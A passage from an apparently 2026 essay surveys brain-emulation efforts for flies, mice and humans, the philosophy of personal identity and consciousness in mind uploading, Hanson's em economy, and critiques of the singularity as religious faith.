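Andregg also claimed 91 per cent behavioural accuracy, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). The Berkeley work reported the same figure for a brain model with no body, so if Andregg took it from there, it does not measure how well the virtual fly behaves. Two neuroscientists, Shahab Bakhtiari and Alexander Bates, told The Verge that the company had published too little to support its claim. Even Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain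 emulation, objected and asked researchers to agree on what counts as success.

The male fly map prompted another round of demonstrations in September, with people posting videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, checked the code he could find. Most of the demonstrations did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber one had learned a single music track and made little use of its visual input. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

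Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a better test in 2008. They proposed teaching an animal something before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation remembers it. Eon's demonstration did not test memory, because it showed only walking, grooming and feeding, which any fly does. An upload of a person would have to retain a lifetime of memories.

Copying the brain alone may also not be enough. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of how the fly's nervous system connects with the rest of its body. Much of the control of the fly's behavior lies in local circuits rather than in one central place. The 2008 roadmap assumed that an emulation would need the brain and only some parts of the body, and the fly results make it harder to say which parts.

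#### The mouse

A team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions has simulated an entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* gives its size as nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the team built the simulation from databases of cell types and of connections between regions. It therefore represents a typical mouse and could not contain any particular mouse's memories. Researchers want to use it to study diseases such as epilepsy, for which a typical mouse is good enough.

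Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That looks unlikely if it means copying an actual mouse's brain, because even optimists expect mapping its wiring alone to take about five years.

### From a mouse to a person

Computers can already simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses that ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its designers estimated the connections from brain scans that average over blocks three millimetres wide, so they had to guess the wiring inside each block.

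In November, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported that a Stanford project plans to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. A model trained to reproduce recordings could help doctors, but it would be closer to the diary example than to an upload.

The real wiring would be much harder to get. Photographing a whole human brain in enough detail would produce 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes of images, at least 250,000 times as much data as the simplest model in Sandberg and Bostrom's table. Finishing in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The experts who checked the human sample spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, checking 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years.

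These costs are falling quickly. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares two estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated up to 17 years and at least $7 billion, most of it for human checking. The essay now estimates about five years and $100 million. Three advances help explain the drop. A gel swells brain tissue to twenty times its normal size so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections, protein labels give each neuron its own colour, and AI does most of the checking. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so mapping one at the same price per cubic millimetre would cost about $300 billion. That is a huge sum for science, but governments and companies have spent as much on other things.

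The essay predicts that the first human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades. Its author originally hoped that emulations would help make AI safe, but is less sure now because AI is developing so fast. The speed of AI development is also a problem for Moravec's plan. If machines overtake people long before anyone can upload a mind, people can't keep up by uploading, although the machines might help them catch up later. Better AI could trace neurons and design microscopes, but somebody would still have to slice and photograph every brain.

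### What a wiring map leaves out

A wiring map shows which neurons touch and at how many points. It does not directly show how strong the signal is at each contact, how learning changes the contact, or how chemicals such as octopamine change the way a fly's neurons respond.

These omissions matter even in the worm. Researchers switched on individual neurons with light and measured how others responded, testing more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often took paths that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. The worm's genes encode more than 300 small signalling proteins of this kind. Models of other brains have gaps too. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models on ten features, and none did well on all of them.

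A scan can include some of the chemistry, because swollen tissue keeps many of its proteins in place. Researchers have labelled about 20 kinds in the same piece of mouse brain. The learning rules may also not have to come from the person being uploaded. If all neurons of one type learn in the same way, researchers could work out the rule in animals or in human tissue and would need only the wiring and connection strengths from the individual. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly recommend learning how structure determines activity in small animals and applying the result to larger brains.

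The plan is sensible, but nobody has completed its first step for any animal. An emulation of a person would also be hard to check. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain, so no one could compare an emulation with the original cell by cell.

#### Why the scan destroys the brain

Slicing a living person's brain would kill them. Scanning it from outside would avoid this but faces physical obstacles. A living brain moves with every heartbeat, by 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres in cats. Magnetic resonance imaging can't resolve anything smaller than about 8 thousandths of a millimetre in living tissue, because water molecules drift too far during the scan. The roadmap calls for detail more than a thousand times finer.

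If the scan destroys the brain, the usual suggestion is that people could wait until they were dying, when they would have less to lose. This makes the method easier to accept, but the first human upload would still be an experiment, and if the scan missed something important, nobody could repeat it on the same brain. Even a successful copy might not be the same person.

### Are brains too different from computers?

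The science writer Adam Becker makes a more basic objection in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that brains and computers differ too much for uploading to work, however good the scanners get.

The word "uploading" is misleading because a brain has no separate program to copy. A computer's program can be moved to another machine because it is separate from the hardware, whereas a brain's wiring does what software would do. That wiring changes as the brain uses it, and hormones and signals from the body affect it all the time.

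Emulation doesn't need a file, and the brain doesn't have to be a computer. Forecasters can calculate what the weather will do, and the weather isn't a computer either. Their forecasts go wrong after a week or two because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow, and an emulated brain would probably drift from the original in the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom don't think this matters, because real brains are noisy and the emulation only has to do something the original might have done, just as a good weather model still produces believable weather a month ahead.

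Emulation requires the important details to be coarse enough to measure and calculate, and Becker's objection is strongest if they are not. Experiments on flies could help to settle this. If models keep improving no matter how fine the chemistry researchers add, he is probably right. If a model of neurons, synapses and a few chemicals retains what a particular fly learned before its scan, he is probably wrong about flies, and there would be less reason to think that people are different.

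## Would the upload be the same person, and who would control it?

Even an emulation that kept all of a person's memories might not be that person. The problem is easiest to see when the brain scan does no damage. Suppose a man called Dave has such a scan on Monday. On Tuesday he wakes up at home, and his emulation wakes up in a simulated bedroom inside a computer. Both remember Dave's childhood and the form he signed on Monday, and both think they own his house. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls the man at home BioDave and the emulation DigiDave.

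BioDave, the biological original, and DigiDave, the upload, can't both be Dave. If they were, they would be one and the same thing, but only one of them is eating breakfast in a kitchen. Derek Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* uses two white billiard balls to distinguish this kind of sameness, called numerical identity, from similarity. The balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. This much follows from logic, but philosophers disagree about almost everything else in the case.

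Most people would say that BioDave is Dave, since nothing happened to him except a scan. Chalmers argues that if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original brain survives, it is hard to see why destroying that brain would turn him into Dave, because the technicians would have built him in the same way. A destructive scan would then kill Dave and leave a digital twin who believes he survived. One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that Dave is his closest successor, which is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave otherwise. But then whether DigiDave is Dave would depend on what happened to a separate body.

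### Kurzweil's pattern

In *Who am I?*, Kurzweil (2002) argues that he can't be his molecules, because most of them change within weeks. He compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, and suggests that he is "a pattern of matter and energy that persists in time". This view is often called patternism. Kurzweil overstates the turnover, since neurons keep their DNA for life, but most of the brain's material does change.

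Ray Kurzweil saw a problem with the idea that an upload would be the same person. If someone copied him in his sleep and told him in the morning that his old body was no longer needed, he would object. He reasoned that the copy isn't him, even though it has his pattern, so copying him and destroying the original would end his life. Replacing his brain bit by bit would also leave a new brain and no old one, so that should end his life too, but his body already replaces itself bit by bit.

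Kurzweil left this as a puzzle in 2002, but in *This is your brain on neural implants* (2012) he concluded that the copy is someone else, while a person who replaces their brain gradually is still the same person. He grants that the two end products are equivalent. They differ only in their histories, so his answer depends on continuity as well as on the pattern.

The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, doubts that a person could be a pattern. Many objects can share one pattern, as all copies of *Moby-Dick* share one sequence of words. If Dave were a pattern, BioDave and DigiDave would be one person, just as two copies of *Moby-Dick* are one book. But a sequence of words never changes, and Dave does when he falls asleep or wakes up. Kurzweil could reply that Dave is one instance of the pattern, like a single printed copy. Olson calls that claim harmless, but it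 gives no reason to think that Dave could move into a computer, any more than one paperback could turn into another.

### A living body

Olson thinks that people are material things, most likely animals. An animal can replace all its matter over the years, but not all at once. Scanning an animal doesn't turn it into information that can be sent elsewhere, and the animal stays where it was, alive or dead. On this view BioDave, the biological original, is Dave, and nobody has ever been uploaded or ever will be.

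He supports this with a story about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who died in 1951. Two societies own a scan of his brain. The Austrian society wants to bring him back to life. The British one wants only a replica to answer its questions, because it thinks he has suffered enough for philosophy. Both societies would have to do the same thing with the scan, so nothing in the procedure could make one result the man himself and the other a copy.

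The animal view also has an awkward consequence. If surgeons moved Dave's brain into another body, the person who woke up would remember Dave's life, and most people feel that Dave would have gone with the brain. But on the animal view Dave would stay behind without a brain, because a brain is an organ, like a liver, and moving it doesn't move the animal. Supporters reply that rival views face what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls the "too-many-thinkers" objection. If Dave isn't the animal sitting in his chair, that animal still has a working brain and presumably thinks, so there are two thinkers in the chair, Dave and the animal.

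### Whether identity matters

Parfit came to believe that people are wrong to worry about whether they will remain the same person. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. Suppose they instead transplant the two halves of Dave's brain into two empty heads, and both people wake up remembering his life. They can't both be Dave, and nothing favours one over the other. Many philosophers who tie identity to memory and character therefore say that a person survives only if there is a single successor. On this view Dave has ceased to exist, though he would have survived if one half had been lost.

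Calling this death is odd when the only difference is that more of Dave's brain survived. Parfit concluded that people have reason to want a future person linked to them by memory, intention and character, whether or not that person is strictly them. This conclusion also applies to scanning. Olson points out that under the single-successor rule an otherwise harmless scan would be fatal, and that Martians could end Olson's life in mid-sentence by copying his brain from a distance without anyone noticing.

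Parfit also thought that questions about identity can be empty. Suppose a surgeon replaces some of his cells with exact duplicates. Parfit survives if none are replaced, and many people think he doesn't if all of them are. At 30, 50 or 70 per cent there may be no answer, and it is hard to believe that a single cell makes the difference. He compares this to learning that a group of trees on a hill counts as a copse, which tells you about the word but nothing new about the trees. Similarly, someone who knows that DigiDave has all of Dave's memories and none of his cells may have nothing left to discover about whether DigiDave is Dave.

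Olson tests this by imagining that criminals will scan him and then torture either him or the copy, and that they let him choose. If the copy has everything that matters, he should be indifferent, but he would much rather they tortured the copy, and most people would probably agree. But the copy would wake up remembering that it had made this choice and expecting to be spared, so the preference may only show how strongly people identify with their present bodies. Olson isn't very confident about the case, and Parfit found his own conclusion hard to believe.

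*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that if identity is only a matter of patterns, uploading may be possible, but its supporters then have to explain why anyone should want to survive that way.

### Slowly or all at once

Chalmers imagines that surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave. Each month he seems to be the same person he was the month before, so after 100 months, when his whole brain is silicon, he is still Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to say that one small replacement killed him, or that he died gradually without noticing.

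The surgeons could then work faster, taking hours, minutes or seconds. If Dave survives a replacement that takes seconds, he would presumably survive an instant one, which is a destructive upload. So Chalmers has one argument that destructive uploading is death and another that it is survival, and at least one of them must be wrong. He leans towards survival but would hesitate before such an upload, and he considers gradual replacement the safest method. The intermediate stages may preserve identity. A ship whose owners replace its planks one at a time seems to remain the same ship, unlike a duplicate built from scratch.

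Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy preserve identity equally well. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider also think both methods raise the same issues, but conclude that people should be pessimistic about both. Even if all four are right that speed makes no difference, whether to upload remains an open question.

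| View | Harmless scan | Scan that destroys the brain | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is a pattern | Both are Dave | DigiDave is Dave | Dave survives |
| A person is a living body | BioDave is Dave | Dave is dead | Dave never moves into the computer |
| Memory and character, with a single successor | Neither is Dave | DigiDave is Dave | Dave survives |
| The closest successor is Dave | BioDave is Dave | DigiDave is Dave | Dave survives |
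| Parfit: identity isn't what matters | Both have what matters | DigiDave has what matters | The result has what matters |

In a 2020 poll of professional philosophers, 54 per cent of those who answered the question thought that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27 per cent thought it would be survival. They were more evenly split about a machine that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter, which 40 per cent considered death and 35 per cent survival. Both procedures make a copy, but only the second makes it out of living tissue, so some of the doubt about uploading is probably about computers rather than copying.

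### Would the upload be conscious?

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers could satisfy a Chinese speaker outside even though he understood no Chinese, and he thought a computer does nothing more than this. Critics replied that the whole system, man and instructions together, might understand. They also asked about a program that simulated every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is roughly what an upload would be. Searle answered that the man could simulate the neurons by operating valves in a network of water pipes laid out like the brain, and there would still be no understanding. He added that simulating something does not reproduce its effects, since a simulated storm doesn't make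 anyone wet.

Chalmers accepts the point about storms but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend on what a thing is made of, and others only on how its parts interact. Searle puts consciousness in the first group, and functionalists put it in the second.

Chalmers defends the functionalist view by going back to gradual replacement. Each artificial neuron responds to signals exactly as the old one did, so Dave's behaviour can't change, and he goes on saying that he sees red. His experience could vanish when one particular neuron is replaced, but that seems absurd. It could fade, but then Dave would at some stage see only grey while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers thinks that no sane person could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that Dave's experience remains.

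This is the best argument that uploads could be conscious, but a follower of Searle can deny two of its assumptions. It assumes that a computer can calculate everything a neuron does and that people are reliable judges of their own experience. The second assumption is weaker, because the artificial neurons would make Dave say that nothing had changed no matter what had happened to his experience.

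Schneider advises people to wait and see. In *Artificial You* (2019) she suggests replacing a small part of the brain that supports consciousness with a chip, then asking patients whether they notice anything missing. A reported loss would be a clear warning, but a report of no loss would prove less, because a chip that perfectly imitated the neurons it replaced would produce the same report whether or not the patient had lost some consciousness. Kurzweil expects people to accept machines as conscious once the machines show all the right emotional cues, but he calls this a political and psychological prediction, not something scientists could verify.

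### Minds as files

Once a mind runs as a program, the people who run it can copy it. Gradual uploading has this problem too. Even if Dave's mind were moved to the computer one neuron at a time, with only one Dave at every stage, an engineer could make ten copies of him afterward.

The simplest human brain model in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap needs 8,000 terabytes, so copying it over a line that carries 100 gigabits per second would take about a week. An uploaded mind could be backed up, and it would be easy to pause. After a pause, it would notice only that the world had jumped forward. Mark Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, thinks that an upload preserves the type of a person but not the particular individual, as a new printing preserves a novel but not a burnt copy of it. He argues that saving the type may be worth losing the individual.

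Searching or editing a mind would be harder, because someone could copy a brain without understanding it. But an owner could do both by trial and error. To find out what Dave knows, the owner could start a copy, question it, delete it and try a different approach on a new copy, which wouldn't remember the earlier attempts. To make Dave more obedient, the owner could alter a thousand copies at random and keep the one that behaved best. This is speculation, but it requires no technology beyond the emulation itself.

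Merging is the most doubtful operation. If two Daves spent a day apart, each would have memories the other lacked. Programmers can often combine two versions of a text file because each word has its own place. Brains seem to store many memories in the same connections, so adding one Dave's new memories to the other's might damage both. In Kurzweil's *Dialog from Chapter 7 of "The Singularity is Near"*, a character from 2104 combines her thought patterns with someone else's when she wants to, but Kurzweil doesn't explain how.

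Vinge thought that merging would change what a self is. In 1993 he asked what would happen "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and when a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. He argued that ordinary ethics assumes separate minds that exchange only a little information through speech and writing. He suggested that people might one day tell themselves from others by how much information passes between them each second.

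Evidence from human brains gives this idea some support. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a brain, and when surgeons cut them to treat epilepsy, the halves can sometimes act on separate information. The rule also sensibly counts BioDave and DigiDave as two people, since they have no direct link. But bandwidth can't be enough by itself. Two banks' computers can exchange data faster than any two people talk, and nobody thinks the banks share a mind. The two sides would also have to use what they exchange to think together.

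### The economy of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson worked out what cheap copying would do to wages. He assumes that engineers learn to emulate brains before anyone builds AGI, and calls the emulated people "ems". Suppose a human lawyer earns $60 an hour, and the computer that runs an equally good em costs $2 an hour. Whoever runs the em makes $58 an hour, so they have a reason to run more. Competition among the ems pushes wages down until they settle near $2, which no human lawyer could live on. Even if most lawyers refused to be copied, wages would still fall, because copies of one good lawyer could supply the whole market.

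Hanson uses standard social science to work out the rest of the scenario. Most ems live in a few hot, crowded cities of computers and spend their time in virtual reality. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human. Many are "spurs", copies that do one task and then end. The economy might double every month, so the era could be over in a year or two, though it would feel like millennia to the ems. Humans retire and live on their investments.

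The argument about wages is standard economics, and given free copying it is hard to fault. But it depends on the law, since a government could limit copying, set a minimum wage for ems or give each copy a share of what it earns. Low wages wouldn't have to mean misery, because a pleasant virtual house might cost almost nothing to simulate.

The rest is much less secure. The economist Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling, which would multiply output about 17 million times in two years, the book's "single craziest claim". He also argued that employers would copy the most docile people they could find, so an em workforce would behave more like robots than like the humans in Hanson's social science. Hanson rejected both criticisms, but employers would have an obvious reason to choose docile workers and could do so again with every round of copying. The journalist Sarah O'Connor complained that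 the book covered rights and morality too briefly. Rights matter to the forecast itself, since they would determine whether anyone was allowed to run ems this way.

Hanson's starting assumption now looks unlikely, because programs not copied from a brain already do skilled work, while nobody has fully emulated even a fly's brain. But his argument about wages still applies to any worker that costs little to copy, whether or not it is a brain emulation.

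### Who holds the switch

An upload would depend on whoever ran its hardware for every moment of thought. The operator could slow it down, charge it rent or stop it at any time. People already depend on others for food and medicine, but nobody can pause them. Kurzweil's gradual route, which philosophers find safest for identity, would lead to the same dependence because the neurons in the cloud would run on a company's servers.

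The operator could also read and alter the mind's memory. Encryption would protect a stored copy, but a computer normally has to decrypt a program to run it. Some cryptographic methods can calculate on data that stays encrypted, but they are far slower, which would be a serious handicap for a mind that already needed a supercomputer.

Vinge feared that minds equal to our own would end up as components of larger ones. Some might do nothing but process signals, and others would have a single-minded dedication that would count as mental illness today. He saw a possible remedy in I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge liked the rule but conceded that it was hard to say what the stronger party would gain by following it. Legal rights would be a firmer protection, but it isn't clear who would hold them. Chalmers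 presumes that DigiDave, the uploaded copy of Dave, would have some rights. But he finds it natural that BioDave, the biological original, should keep Dave's possessions and friends, which would leave DigiDave with no money to pay for the computer he runs on.

The law would also need a new definition of death. Suppose Dave, now an upload, starts a spur (a temporary copy of himself) at nine o'clock and deletes it at ten. If survival depends on continuity of memory and character, this is like forgetting an hour. If the spur was a separate person, Dave has killed someone. A spur that ran a thousand times faster than a human would have experienced about six weeks in that hour. Pausing a mind and never restarting it would have the same effect as deleting it, but the operator could always claim to be planning to restart it.

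People can already pay to have their brains frozen after death, in case a later technology can revive or upload them. As Chalmers notes, they have to leave instructions, which should depend on whether they think an upload made from the frozen brain would be them.

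## Is the singularity a scientific forecast or a matter of faith?

Critics have long said that belief in the singularity is a religion because, like a prophecy of the end times, it sets a date and promises a transformed humanity and eternal life. Kurzweil's version fits this description, since he expects people to merge with their machines by 2045 and escape death by doing so.

The charge that the singularity is a religious idea fits Kurzweil's version better than others. Vinge gave a range of dates but thought that people might die out, and Good's argument is about machines and doesn't involve eternal life. Even if Kurzweil's hopes are religious, machines might still be able to improve themselves.

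### The shape of an apocalypse

In February 2005, months before *The Singularity Is Near* came out, the *Boston Globe* columnist Alex Beam called the singularity "a Buck Rogers vision of the hypothetical Christian Rapture". Buck Rogers is a comic-strip spaceman, and the Rapture is the event in which many evangelical Protestants expect Christ to take believers up to heaven. By the time IEEE Spectrum published *Waiting for the Rapture*, the singularity had the nickname "the rapture of the geeks".

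In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: people feel out of place in the world as it is, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live there. He found all three in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil, who complain that human brains learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. They look forward to a virtual world that people will enter by leaving their bodies behind, and Moravec expected future minds to simulate the dead well enough to bring them back. In this story, evolution replaces God and makes the ending just as certain.

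A list of resemblances is weak evidence, because plenty of political programmes also promise unhappy people a better world and a new kind of person. Geraci's comparison with Japan is stronger evidence. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) writes that followers of Shinto there find spiritual power in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When industrial robots first arrived, factories often held ceremonies with Shinto priests to welcome them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. The Japanese stories give robots a place in this world, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil want machines to help people leave their bodies. So a society's religious background probably influences which future its engineers find attractive. Geraci leaves open whether Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions will come true.

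The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn felt the attraction herself when she read Kurzweil in 2006, a few years after she had left Bible school and lost her faith. In *God in the Machine*, O'Gieblyn (2017) recalls that her teachers had divided history into stages that led to Christ's return, and Kurzweil divided it into epochs that led to the singularity. He offered her redemption without the problem of why a good God would allow so much suffering, which had ended her faith.

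Belief in the singularity even has a version of hell in Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which an all-powerful and otherwise kind AI punishes people who did not work to bring it into existence. Fisher and Severini note that others have compared the thought experiment to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists.

#### The Jesuit and the Omega Point

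In an essay that the Oxford Martin School republished, O'Gieblyn also argues that hopes for a technological future like Kurzweil's grew out of Christian prophecy. In the late nineteenth century the Russian Orthodox ascetic Nikolai Fedorov argued that people should raise the dead themselves, through knowledge and common labour. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, proposed in 1949 that a worldwide network of machines would let human minds merge and eventually reach what he called the Omega Point, where humanity would join with God. His friend Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist, took up the idea without the religion and suggested the name "transhumanism" in a 1951 lecture.

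The Omega Point resembles Kurzweil's hope that intelligence will fill the universe, but it is harder to show that one led to the other. The philosopher John Gray, who made the same comparison in The New York Review of Books in 2011, found nothing in Kurzweil's work to suggest that he knew Teilhard's. Fisher and Severini call a direct link possible. O'Gieblyn's history also explains only part of the idea. It accounts for the hope of merging and living for ever, but not for Good's argument about machines that design better machines, which he reached independently of Teilhard.

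A religious origin would not make the idea false. O'Gieblyn mentions the alchemists, some of whom wanted an elixir that would imitate the resurrection of the body, and nobody rejects modern chemistry because it grew out of alchemy. Gray agrees that the religious affinities "do not invalidate Kurzweil's arguments".

### "Not yet"

In *Thought Experiments* (2005), published in Asimov's Science Fiction, the interviewer could not tell whether the singularity was "a technical belief system or a spiritual one". Kurzweil hasn't tried very hard to settle the question. He answered "Not yet" when asked, for a documentary about his life, whether God exists.

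The answer is a joke, but also a fair summary of his beliefs. He expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it fills the universe, and he writes that evolution moves "inexorably toward this conception of God".

Gray mainly objects that Kurzweil leaves science behind at this point. In Darwin's theory, evolution has no goal. Kurzweil says its goal is greater order, treats greater order as progress, and concludes that the purpose of human life is to promote it. No measurement could confirm these claims. Gray is right, but Kurzweil's forecast doesn't need a cosmic purpose, and his figures for the cost of computing would be the same without one.

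Some of Kurzweil's personal hopes are harder to separate from faith. His father died in 1970, and Kurzweil keeps boxes of his letters, photographs and financial documents in a storage unit. He believes that AI will one day use them, along with DNA samples, to bring his father back. O'Gieblyn compares this hope to the Apostle Paul's promise that "we shall all be changed". A program built from those boxes would have to make up whatever they left out. The exponential growth in technology that Kurzweil predicts would not help, because the missing information no longer exists.

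Gray also asks why anyone should want Kurzweil's future. He argues that love and courage require people to be separate from one another, so a merged cosmic mind would lose most of what people value. This objection doesn't depend on whether the dates Kurzweil predicts are right.

### Who benefits from believing it

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks engineers took up the idea because they are "as terrified by the human condition as anyone else", a remark quoted in Big Think's *Singularity Is a Religion Just for Digital Geeks*. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) describes a wealthy and influential group of technologists who believe that computers will inevitably become better than people and take over. He thinks this belief leads other people to forget that they can decide what to build, and he objects to that more than to the comfort engineers get from the idea.

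He compares AI to a god whose priests grow rich. Workers might have built a pyramid for a deity, but the elite benefited. His modern example is translation software. Companies present it as an artificial mind, but it relies on examples collected every day from millions of human translators. The companies don't pay the translators for these examples, and the public doesn't notice because it credits the machine.

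Lanier's complaint about pay applies to far more people now, because today's models learn from almost everyone who has written anything online. His claim that AI is a "fake thing" has not lasted. One of the empty promises he listed in 2014 was a program that could hold a full conversation, which today's models can do.

Fisher and Severini add to his point about agency by arguing that if AGI does become inevitable, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Vinge made a similar argument about competition, but treated the race as a fact of nature. Unlike believers in the Second Coming, believers in AGI can help bring it about by paying for the computers it needs. That is a good reason to be wary when someone with a product to sell calls the future unstoppable. The forecast could still be right, and the claim may even help it come true.

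In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a harsher, political charge. In Fisher and Severini's summary, they argue that techno-optimism and its brand of transhumanism owe less to science than to an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and a new wave of eugenics. The reference to eugenics has some basis in Huxley's part in the history. But a belief can serve the powerful and still be true, so the charge can't settle whether machines will overtake people. It matters much more for Kurzweil's vision of a transformed humanity, because somebody would have to decide which changes to people count as improvements.

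#### Nearer dangers

The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the singularity to an urban legend because it combines a little scientific plausibility with a punch line that makes people shudder. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, Dennett (2015) wrote that it distracts people from a danger that requires no further breakthroughs, which is that they are handing over decisions to machines that don't understand what they are doing. Each step makes sense by itself. It is sensible to use a calculator for long sums, and a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic program risks a lawsuit. But people lose the skills they stop using, which leaves them helpless when the machines fail.

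The danger Dennett described, of people giving up control to clueless machines, is real, but it doesn't make the singularity any less likely. People could give up control to machines cleverer than themselves in the same way, a little at a time and for good reasons, and machines have become much less clueless since 2015. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* Dennett agreed that conscious AI was possible in principle, because people are themselves "robots made of robots made of robots", though he did not expect anyone to build it.

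Steven Pinker went further in 2008, when he wrote that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He pointed out that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible. The domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars he had read about as a child had never arrived. He added that processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem.

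Pinker's warning is sound when applied to science fiction. It works less well against Good, who proposed a mechanism that can be checked rather than just a picture of the future. Pinker's examples also failed for lack of demand. Engineers could probably have built a domed city, but hardly anyone wanted to pay for one, whereas companies are paying enormous sums for AI.

### Two views of history

Fisher and Severini set out to explain why well-informed people disagree so completely about AI. They call those who expect it to transform society "transformationalists" and those who don't "skeptics". They found that the two camps differ more in how they see history than in what they know about the technology, and they traced the dispute to three questions:

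- Can anything that isn't alive be intelligent, and could we tell if it was?
- How far into the past should a forecaster look for trends, and how far ahead should they extend them?
- Will new ideas keep arriving faster than new obstacles?

They argue that nobody can settle these questions by scientific proof. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has similarly put the related quarrel between optimists and pessimists down to temperament, describing himself as "mildly depressed". People with the same technical training do disagree. Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers in 2017 whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Of those who answered, 29 per cent thought it probably was, 50 per cent thought it probably wasn't, and the rest put the chance at about even.

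The sceptics rely on assumptions too. Theodore Modis, who argues that Kurzweil mistakes S-curves for exponentials, says he has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone else in history. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people online to level off at about 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent. He had offered the figure only as a rough illustration, but his belief that growth must level off did not enable him to predict the level.

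Fisher and Severini conclude that the transformationalist case depends more on "a sort of faith in technology" than on anything like science. That is a reasonable description of Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can, and of Kurzweil's "destiny", because both men treat the outcome as certain. It is less fair to Bostrom, whose 2009 forecast was conditional, as ordinary forecasts are. He wrote that it depended on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and he thought both were likely but could not guarantee either.

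Many proponents answer the charge of faith by pointing out that they no longer use mystical language. They had good reasons to drop it; one participant in Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*, for example, complained that people offered the singularity as the answer to illness, climate change and poverty alike. But changing the language doesn't answer the charge if the claim stays the same. Fisher and Severini observe that Mustafa Suleyman avoids talking about a cosmic purpose, yet still describes technology as if it had a fate of its own.

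Some of the dispute can now be tested with data, although a claim that the singularity is destined to happen cannot. Economists estimate the return on AI research, which is close to measuring whether new ideas keep ahead of new obstacles, and more data could bring their estimates closer together. Modis tried to test the exponential trend in 2021. He reported that no milestone as important as the transistor or the internet had appeared in twenty years, although the trend implied there should have been five. His test has the same weakness as Kurzweil's chart, since he had to choose the milestones.

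### The dates so far

A forecast needs an event, a date and a way to tell whether the event has happened. Von Foerster's population formula had all three, and it failed. The best-known predictions about machine intelligence are vaguer.

| Who and when | What they predicted | By when | December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | An ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Failed | No machine of the time came close |
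| Moravec (1988) | Computers powerful enough for human-level AI | 2010 | Partly met | Depends on how much computing a brain does |
| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Partly met | Machines beat the best people in some fields only |
| Moravec (1998) | Human-level AI | 2040 | Open | Fourteen years left |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Human-level AI | 2029 | Partly met | AI does much skilled work but is still unreliable at some of it |
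| Kurzweil (2005) | The singularity | 2045 | Open | Nineteen years left |

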